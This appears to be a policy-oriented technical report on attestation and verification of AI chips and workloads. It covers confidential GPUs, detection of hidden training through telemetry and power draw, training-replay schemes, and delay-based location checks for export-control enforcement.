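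Meta openly accepts two security gaps in the H100, which encrypts neither its memory nor the NVLink traffic between GPUs. Its reasons include the chip's packaging, the speed of the connections and the lack of any commercial device for tapping them. These are reasonable grounds to think an attack would be difficult today, but they could weaken if someone built such a device. Meta says it is evaluating newer hardware, such as Blackwell, that encrypts NVLink.

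### Confidential GPUs for rent

Apple, Google and Meta each control the software in the services described so far, even where Apple's runs on Google's machines. Cloud companies also rent confidential GPUs to customers who bring their own software and want to keep that software or their data private from the cloud company.

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines with Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, which customers could rent as a preview in June 2026 in every region that had the ordinary version. Google lists the processor protection as AMD SEV, without specifying whether it is SEV-SNP, the version that guards against tampering. Customers can run any program that works in the virtual machine, and they are responsible for checking the attestation before sending in any secrets. Google has also released software that encrypts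 a user's prompt until it reaches an attested server, and encrypts the answer on its way back.

A related product, Confidential Space, is for organisations that want to combine their data without showing it to each other. Several hospitals, for example, could train a model on all their patient records. The data stays encrypted until attestation shows that the environment is genuine and is running the program the parties have authorised. That program then receives the keys. Google made the H100 version generally available in 2026. It also added Intel as an alternative verifier, so customers no longer have to rely on Google to verify its own machines.

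TPUs have been slower to gain hardware-enforced confidential computing. In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which it and AMD call the first cloud TPU system to offer it. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the AMD host processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Some customers will be able to install the system in their own data centres. At the time of the announcement, Google had not published important details of the system's security, and its documentation still said that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

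None of these announcements gives the number of customers or the share of GPUs that run in confidential mode, so they show that the services exist but not that they are common.

An AI company could use the same hardware to protect its model weights from theft, by storing them encrypted and releasing the key only to an attested environment. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* calls this an important step for laboratories that want to meet the strictest security standards, and cites a report on the idea by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs. That report describes a design, which is weaker evidence than an operator's account of a running system, and the detailed public accounts from Apple, Google and Meta are mainly about protecting users' data.

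### Scientific centres

A supercomputer may have thousands of nodes (individual servers), which often load a shared operating-system image over the network when they start. Secure boot and measured boot can cover this image too, but someone still has to collect and check the measurements.

Keylime is an open-source tool that runs a small program on each node to send signed TPM measurements to a central verifier. Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists several uses, including raising an alert when someone makes an unauthorised change to a machine and releasing the key to an encrypted data store once the machine has passed attestation. A centre can therefore choose whether to simply receive an alert when a machine fails or to deny the machine access to data. Keylime works only with TPMs, so it does not collect reports signed by GPUs.

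Stricter enforcement requires connecting attestation to the software that sets up the nodes. OpenStack's *Attestation Interface and Keylime Integration* is a design for doing this in its widely used open-source system for running clouds. If Keylime flagged a node as compromised, setup would stop and the node would not go into service. *Proposal to Integrate Keylime for Enrollment and Continuous Attestation* suggests adding Keylime to management software for HPC clusters, beginning with a test setup.

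Both of these are plans, and there is little public evidence of scientific centres running Keylime on their main machines. The preparation it requires may be one reason. In ESI, a project for sharing physical servers between organisations, every node needs an active TPM 2.0, the Keylime program and a private network for attestation, plus secure boot if administrators want to check the boot sequence. SUSE warns that TPM use is off by default on SUSE Linux Micro, its version of Linux for servers. Measured boot doesn't happen until an administrator turns it on in the firmware settings, so a centre could own many machines with TPMs and never have used them.

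Some centres do go further for sensitive data. RAMSES, a supercomputer at the University of Cologne, is one example.

Keylime can also check files while a machine is running, using a Linux feature called IMA that hashes them as the system opens them. This works well for system files, which change only when an administrator updates them. Scientists often recompile their programs, and every new version has a new hash. A centre that also checked these programs would have to approve each version or put up with constant alerts.

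Apptainer, a container program designed for scientific computing, lets the author of a container sign it, and an administrator can block containers that lack a signature from an approved key. But researchers can often sign their own containers, and a signed container may hold a compiler or a Python interpreter that runs whatever code the researcher supplies next. Signatures therefore work well for identifying who made a container and whether anyone has altered it since, but poorly for restricting what someone computes.

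### Comparing the systems

The table sets out what each system checks and what happens when a check fails.

| System | What is signed | What is measured | Who verifies | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Every program | All code on the server | User's device | Device withholds its request |
| Google Titan | Titan's firmware and each server's certificate | Firmware and operating system | Titan and Google's credential service | Server receives no jobs |
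| Binary Authorization for Borg | Record of how the code was built | Hashes of the built program | Google's cluster software | Job does not start, except in an emergency |
| Google Private AI Compute | All production code | Servers' software, from boot onwards | Mostly Google's internal service | Servers cannot connect |
| Meta Private Processing | GPU firmware | Virtual machine image, GPU firmware and settings | User's device; virtual machine for the GPU | Device does not connect, or virtual machine shuts down |
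| Google Confidential Space with H100 | GPU firmware | Environment and authorised program | Google or Intel | Program gets no keys |
| Keylime | Boot software, if secure boot is on | Boot stages and chosen files | The centre's own server | Alert, or a withheld key |

Apple can limit its servers to a complete list of approved programs because it writes nearly all of them and the servers' only job is to run its own models. Google has far more software, so it approves programs based on the process that produced them instead of keeping a fixed list, and it still needs exceptions. A cloud company or scientific centre can do neither for its users' code unless it reviews that code or turns many users away.

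Attestation can cover code that customers write themselves, as it does in Confidential Space. The data owners agree on one program in advance and release their keys only to that program. This works because the person running the program needs those keys. A scientist running their own code on their own data needs only the use of the machine.

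## What can attestation reveal about the program being run?

Attestation can identify exactly which files a machine loaded, but not what those files will do. Two versions of a program that differ by one comment can behave identically and still have different hashes. A single hash can also cover very different jobs, which matters more to anyone who wants to restrict AI work.

### One container, three jobs

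Suppose a cloud company offers a standard container holding the Python interpreter and PyTorch, a machine-learning package. Three customers start it on identical confidential virtual machines, each with an H100, and then supply a folder with a script and data. The first customer's script trains a language model, the second's fits a model that predicts protein shapes, and the third's simulates air flowing over a wing. PyTorch can run the simulation too because it is basically a library for fast arithmetic on large arrays.

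The CPU's attestation covers the virtual machine's firmware and operating system, and the operating system can add the container's hash. The GPU reports its own firmware and settings. All these values are the same for the three jobs because the scripts and data arrived after the measurements, so the verifier receives three reports that differ only in details such as the nonce and the identity of each chip.

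An interpreter is a program that reads another program as data and carries it out, so even a correct hash of the interpreter provides no information about the program it runs.

### What else a launch-time hash misses

Some code doesn't exist when the machine takes its measurements. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine-learning packages PyTorch and TensorFlow can compile new GPU kernels while a job is running. A list of hashes made in advance won't cover these kernels.

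People can also change a system after it passes attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across a cluster. A Kubernetes administrator can open a shell inside a confidential virtual machine with one command and act as its most privileged user. The attestation report from launch is still genuine, but it doesn't reflect any changes the administrator has made since.

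An attacker can change what a program does without altering its code. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. If the function writes too much data into a fixed-size space in memory, the excess can overwrite this address and send the program to a different one. Researchers have shown that this works on GPUs. Nvidia's GPUs also lack a way to mark memory as data only, so an attacker may be able to write new instructions there and run them.

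Finally, a program's behaviour depends on its settings. A few numbers in a configuration file could determine whether the same training program carries out a student's small experiment or a very large training run.

### Measuring more, and knowing what was measured

The most direct remedy is to hash the application and its inputs too. Schambach and colleagues add a module to the virtual machine's operating system that hashes the AI application as it runs and signs the result. A separate service, in its own trusted execution environment, releases the keys to the user's data only if the hash matches the user's policy. An administrator who opens a shell doesn't get the keys, and the system blocks the usual ways of copying a program's memory. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter language model on an H200, the researchers measured no slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine itself.

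In the container example, hashing the scripts and data would distinguish the three jobs, but the verifier would not recognize the hashes. Someone would have to show it the scripts, or vouch for them, before it could tell which job trains a language model, and would have to do so again after every change.

Public source code helps outsiders find out what a program does, but they also need to know that the machine is running a program built from that source. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because build tools may record the time or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences. Anyone can then compile the published source with the same tools and check that the resulting program's hash matches the attested one, without trusting the company that built the original.

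Someone still has to read the source code to learn what the program does. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do, although people can carefully review particular programs. A reproducible build of PyTorch would help the verifier understand PyTorch itself, but it wouldn't reveal what the customer's script does inside the container.

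A stricter option is an image that cannot load new code. It leaves out shells, compilers and interpreters and blocks any code added after launch, much as Apple's Private Cloud Compute does. The measurement then covers all the code that can run until the next restart, unless an attacker finds a flaw. This is harder to guarantee on a GPU that can execute data as code.

How much such an image reveals depends on the job. If it contains one model's weights and a program that only uses them to answer questions, the verifier knows fairly precisely what the machine is for. A general training program reveals less, because the operator can still choose the model and the data. The approach therefore suits a chatbot service much better than a research cluster.

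### Recording the path a program takes

Control-flow attestation checks a program while it runs. A compiled program consists of short blocks of instructions, each of which runs straight through and then passes control to another. Someone first analyses the program to map the permitted moves between blocks. The machine then records which blocks the program enters, and a verifier compares the record with the map. Researchers have worked on this for CPUs since at least 2016. WarpGuard, which Lindenmeier and colleagues developed mainly at Nvidia, extends it to programs that use both a CPU and a GPU.

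A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, so recording each one would produce far too much data. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp carry out the same instruction together. WarpGuard makes one 16-byte record for the whole warp, which cuts the number of records by a factor of up to 32. When threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another, and WarpGuard records each branch.

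Whenever the CPU launches a GPU kernel, WarpGuard also records the kernel's hash, the number and arrangement of threads, and the place in the CPU program that launched it. The design lists the kernels and settings allowed at each place. This could catch an attacker who swapped one legitimate kernel for another, such as a robot's obstacle detector for a different model, even if the CPU's path and the GPU's path each looked normal.

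The researchers built a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. They reproduced the return-address attack, making a program jump from a function that added 1 to some data to one that added 10. The hash of the code would not have revealed the attack. WarpGuard detected it because the map had no permitted move from the end of the first function into the second.

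WarpGuard's checking was very slow. Recording every block on the GPU made programs in SPECaccel, a set of GPU benchmarks that includes scientific codes, take 2.4 to 128 times as long, with an average of 39.3. Recording only the start of each function reduced the average to 26.7. Eight AI models for tasks such as image recognition ran 15.5 to 120 times slower with every block recorded, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower with only function starts recorded.

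Much of this overhead came from the general-purpose tools that the prototype used to insert its recording code. One benchmark that normally finished in 0.56 seconds spent 63.7 seconds on the insertion alone. A long training run would spread out the insertion time, so the averages probably overstate the slowdown for such a run. But even at the best result with full recording, 2.4 times the normal runtime, a 30-day run would take 72 days. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, which may be fair for a robot's safety monitor but not for large-scale training. They note that hardware tracing can bring the overhead on CPUs below 5%, but no equivalent is publicly available for Nvidia GPUs.

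The prototype collects the CPU's execution path but does not verify it, and a person has to compare the kernel launches with the permitted list. It does not support GPU kernels compiled at run time. It identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash not designed to resist deliberate collisions. More importantly for a regulator, it relies on the integrity of the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA, all of which a machine's owner may control.

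Even a perfect record of a program's execution would need interpretation, because different workloads can use the same code. A language model and a physics simulation can both multiply matrices with the same GPU kernel, and the kernel may execute the same instructions regardless of what the numbers represent.

### What a regulator would want to know

A regulator would probably care less about the exact program than about a few properties of the job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides these into the amount of computation used, the type of workload, and details such as the model and data involved.

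A chip could measure computation by counting its clock cycles or operations and signing the total. Attestation would show that the counter's firmware was genuine. Adding up the computation used for one model is harder, because many chips contribute and the same work could be counted twice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a secure processor beside each chip attach a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result. Tracing the receipts back to the model's random starting weights would give the model's total.

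Another approach is to add up the work an operator declares and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. If little capacity is left over, the chips could not also have done a large secret run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes one difficulty. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations during training instead of storing the results, so a run declared as 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who didn't allow for this could mistake ordinary training for hidden work, and one who allowed too much could miss a violation.

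Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose workload certificates for verifying the model and data in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The operator would declare whether a job was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data would be. Attested system software would check the declaration against the code and the running job, and the chips would sign the result. The software has to look inside the job because an operator could disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless output. The machine must also be unable to run without this software, or the operator could avoid making a certificate. Baker and colleagues say a limited version already exists as open-source software, but they list recognising deliberately disguised weights and data as an unsolved problem.

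### Shavit's snapshots

An earlier proposal avoids checking everything as it happens. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests taking occasional samples of a model's weights and later asking its developer to explain how training produced them. It would work roughly like this:

1. At random times, firmware briefly pauses an AI chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip keeps the hash or sends it to a trusted server, and the developer keeps the weights.
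2. The developer also keeps a "training transcript", which includes the data in order, the training settings and regular copies of the full weights.
3. Inspectors choose some of the developer's chips at random, examine them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer supplies the matching transcript to a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
5. The cluster starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats a short stretch of training, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. It does this for several stretches.
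6. If the transcript passes, the cluster can test whether the run broke any rules, without showing the inspectors the developer's data or code.

Because step 1 takes snapshots at random times, the developer can't predict when to swap in a different model before one is taken. Step 5 repeats only parts of the training because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run.

Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Suppose a rule limits training runs to about 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and a developer with 100,000 H100s continues past the limit, spending as much again over the following year. At full speed this takes about 4,030 chips, or 4% of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and the chance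 of finding some in *n* inspections is:

1 − (1 − 0.038)^*n*

This reaches 90% at about 60 inspections spread over the year. The method works much less well for small runs. With a limit of 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about what training GPT-3 took, the same developer would need 24,300 inspections a year.

Shavit leaves some large problems open. A developer might invent a false transcript that leads to the right weights, and researchers had already found ways to fool earlier schemes of this type. Logging a hash of the planned data and settings before training starts would make a transcript harder to fake, because the developer couldn't yet know what the snapshots would contain. This is difficult for reinforcement learning in which the training data appear only during the run.

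Scientific computing is another problem. Shavit says there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing something like climate modelling, which has no model weights to snapshot. Until someone finds a way, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Checking training by repeating it

Repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers as they go, and adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how the same AI computation can give different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if the low-level steps run in a different order. An honest developer could therefore fail a test that required an exact match.

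These small differences build up over a long run. According to *SciCheck* (2026), training from different random starting points can also produce different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare against. A few steps from a known starting point can be reproduced, apart from rounding differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method that compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, and accepts differences of the size that honest runs produce. The verifier has to set this tolerance carefully, because a loose one makes it easier to cheat undetected.

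*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more complete system for showing which data trained a model. After every training step, the software computes a compact fingerprint of the weights and adds it to a signed chain of records, along with a hash of the data. It also replays randomly chosen steps. The fingerprint would reveal a secret change to only a few weights, and a replay might catch a change to many. Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory.

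That is manageable, at least at this size. Purely cryptographic proofs of training don't require trust in any hardware, but Liu and Sharma think they are usually too slow to be practical. Their own fast version relies on an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. A trusted execution environment might protect that program better.

Replay can show that a declared run happened as described, but a regulator would need another way to detect training runs that the developer never recorded.

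### Telling training from other work by its power use

Training has a recognisable physical pattern. In each step, the chip runs data through the model, works backwards through the model to calculate adjustments, and then updates the weights. Inference only runs data through the model. The weight update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so it tends to draw less power than the rest of the training step.

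In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 different workloads on nine GPU models. Once a second, they read nine counters already built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. The non-AI workloads included scientific codes such as n-body simulations and Fourier transforms.

One classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest deliberately disguised workloads.

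Even an accurate classifier can raise many false alarms when training is rare. This one wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. If the same rate held at a scientific centre that ran 1,000 jobs, ten of them training, it would flag about 30 non-training jobs along with the ten training jobs.

The counter readings also have to be genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that software under the operator's control reads the counters, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Attestation could help if the chip's firmware signed the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp instead took measurements outside the operator's control, by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. Using five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models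 that the classifier had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. An improved detector caught at least 98% of the disguised training, even with the method that was hardest to spot.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of probe differently. The inspector first records the GPU doing its declared work, then later looks for anything that doesn't match. This resembles attestation with power recordings as the reference values. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

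Kimpson tested the method on only one H200 GPU, with a small model. The method also depends on a clean reference recording, so an operator who secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording could make the monitor miss later training.

Putting a probe on every GPU would be a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a single meter for a whole site. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, but they have not tested it on a real data centre. Because the method detects this rhythm, it might also flag scientific simulations that alternate between calculation and communication.

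Network traffic could also provide evidence, but there don't seem to be comparable accuracy figures for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device would make it harder to smuggle out a secretly trained model, but would not directly stop anyone from training one.

### Which claims attestation can support

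The table assumes that the chip's keys and security hardware are intact.

| Claim | Can attestation alone establish it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Yes | Nothing further for this claim |
| It loaded a particular firmware version | Yes | An independent account of what closed firmware does |
| It loaded a particular system image | Yes, if the CPU's report covers the image | Evidence of changes after launch |
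| It is running a particular application | Only if the attested system also measures the application | Its inputs, and a review of what it does |
| It is doing a particular kind of work | No, unless the image can do only one job | Checks on the running job, recomputation or power readings |
| It used a certain total amount of computation | No | A trusted meter on every chip, and a complete list of the chips |

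## Can attestation show where a chip is, and who now requires it?

An attestation report identifies a chip and its firmware but not its location. A server can roughly estimate the location by timing how long the chip takes to send a signed reply. Interest in locating chips comes mainly from US export controls. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

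Chip smuggling is hard to stop because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and somebody could divert it at each sale. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, described this problem in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Tavenner. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls using trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to overseas sites, but it has no routine way to find a chip after the sale.

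### Timing a signed reply

Location verification adds a clock to an ordinary attestation exchange:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives, then checks the signature and the chip's certificates.
4. From the time taken, the landmark calculates how far away the chip could be.

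The signal has to travel there and back, so the calculation is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the landmark. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to this maximum distance.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out China, because a reply through fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. In case part of the route is a radio link, a cautious verifier might use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km per second. A 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still excludes Shenzhen.

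Without a signature requirement, any computer could answer for the chip. A smuggler could leave a machine in Kuala Lumpur to reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. If the landmark requires the chip's signature, that machine has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which adds a measurable delay. As in ordinary attestation, the random number prevents the use of replies prepared in advance. This assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's private key and copied it to the machine in Kuala Lumpur.

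Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip spends signing all lengthen the round trip, and an operator could add more delay on purpose, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is weak evidence because the chip may have moved or may just have a poor connection.

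An honest operator could fail for this reason. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur took 20 milliseconds to sign, the calculated limit would grow by 2,000 km and the measurement could no longer rule out China. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip has to be within the limit for each of them. Locations near a border are still hard to verify. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a landmark in the city would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule China out.

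IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended schemes based on delay as the most promising approach. GPS is much more precise, but IAPS considered it easier to fake. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS also fails inside data centres. Chips that can already attest need little new technology, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration on an H100.

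### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) assesses whether location verification would be useful for enforcing export controls. It considers five kinds of method:

- physical inspections
- inspections by video
- inspections by mail
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies

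CSET calls the last of these ping-based location verification. It judged every method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

To compare the two that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, timed replies detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. However, all the scenarios share one model, and nobody knows the true scale of smuggling. Timed replies also scale better as companies deploy more chips, since an inspector has to travel to each site.

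CSET still wants inspections as a supplement. If a chip replies slowly or not at all, BIS has a reason to investigate, but someone has to visit the site to find out whether the chip is missing or its network connection is faulty.

The system also needs a record of where each chip should be, much as ordinary attestation needs reference values. Knowing that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore is useful only if somebody knows whether it belongs there. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest such as a chip designer having to look for evidence against its own customers.

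IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, assuming a centralised system with follow-up inspections, expects the cost to be feasible but "non-trivial". CSET's estimate is probably the better guide for a government, because a system that produces leads has little effect unless somebody pays to investigate them.

According to CSET, location verification would give investigators leads and make smugglers spend money on evading the checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The report also argues that location verification has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timed replies reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, because a chip in a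 box can't reply. A smuggler who diverts a chip at that stage may never connect it to a landmark, and BIS would then know only that a chip on its list had never replied.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Someone in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will correctly show that it is in Malaysia. The Commerce Department announced rules on this kind of remote access in November 2026.

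### The Chip Security Act

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which is no longer in effect, included location verification. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS made one type of export authorisation under the rule conditional on the applicant showing that chips had not left their destination country, and named delay-based verification as an acceptable method.

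Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would apply to advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two main duties in the original bill. Before export, chips would need "chip security mechanisms," such as periodic location checks through a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

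The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department a lot of discretion. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, quotes the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has reached a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and on-site audits would qualify, so the bill would not necessarily lead to any timed replies or signatures.

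Rehman objects that the bill describes these audits as "periodic" and does not require them to be random or at short notice. An operator who knew the date could move incriminating equipment, or borrow servers to replace missing ones. The concern is reasonable, but the department could presumably fix this in the detailed rules.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises a November interview with Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it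 in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster's account is one side's memory of private conversations, and it doesn't make clear which measures Nvidia's representatives meant. The bill would accept inspections or written statements from companies as well as timed replies, so a company might be able to comply without using timed replies, which are technically harder. But the H100 demonstration and CSET's assessment suggest that timed replies are feasible. "Untested" was the fairer part of the association's objection, since a demonstration does not test a worldwide system. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one.

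In mid-November 2026, Congress was considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December. On 30 November, the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, told reporters that the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). At the start of December, US law still did not require location verification.

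### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

By then, Nvidia had decided to require something similar from some of its customers. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring GPUs in data centres, and made it generally available for free in 2026. The operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to a service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can see which machines are overheating, failing or idle.

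According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent identifies each machine by its hostname, its public and private network addresses, and the serial numbers of its GPUs and disks. It records the versions of the operating system, GPU driver, CUDA and GPU firmware. It also sends regular readings of clock speeds, temperature, memory use and hardware errors.

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to check the GPUs themselves. Its agent sends each GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail, according to a technical post by Nvidia. These checks run once a day or whenever the operator asks, and they work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 but does not attest them, even though the H100 can produce signed reports.

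Passing attestation confirms a GPU's identity and firmware, but the evidence for its location is less clear. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes "compute zones" that group machines by data centre, state or country, but the operator decides which zone each machine belongs to. A machine's public network address is an independent clue, though an operator can disguise it by sending traffic through a computer in another country.

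EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool also uses communication delays to estimate location. Neither Nvidia's technical post nor its user guide mentions this. If the tool does time replies, requiring the GPU to sign a fresh number within the timed exchange would make the result much stronger evidence of the GPU's location. If only the agent had to reply, a copy of it on another computer might be able to do so instead.

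On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, outside the US. The stated purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress about export controls. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's reporters saw it as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud providers in that region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

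At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The new requirement will increase the tool's coverage, but it applies to only one type of customer. A shell company that buys servers to resell in China has no reason to install the agent, and Nvidia would have to notice that the company's chips had never been enrolled. Nvidia also runs the service itself, whereas CSET would have an independent body run it.

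### The burden on operators

Location checks need a network connection for at least long enough to exchange a few messages. That is easy for a cloud company whose customers all work over the internet, but harder for data centres deliberately kept offline, as some are to protect secret or sensitive work. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests on-site audits for those sites.

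The effect on privacy depends heavily on the design. A timed reply reveals which chip sent it and roughly how far away that chip is, and the landmark needs no other information. The CAIS Action Fund argues that, under the bill, companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Fleet Intelligence collects far more data than it would need to locate chips, because Nvidia built it for maintenance. It keeps the data for 365 days by default, but operators can change this. Rahman and Tajdari used some of the same readings, such as temperature and memory use, to distinguish AI training from other work. Nvidia might therefore be able to learn something about what its customers' GPUs are doing, depending on how often the agent takes readings. Operators can inspect the agent's source code and see exactly what it sends.

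Commerce's new remote access rules also add paperwork by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new requirements "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, but would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Location checks could therefore benefit honest buyers if they lead the government to license sales that it would otherwise refuse.

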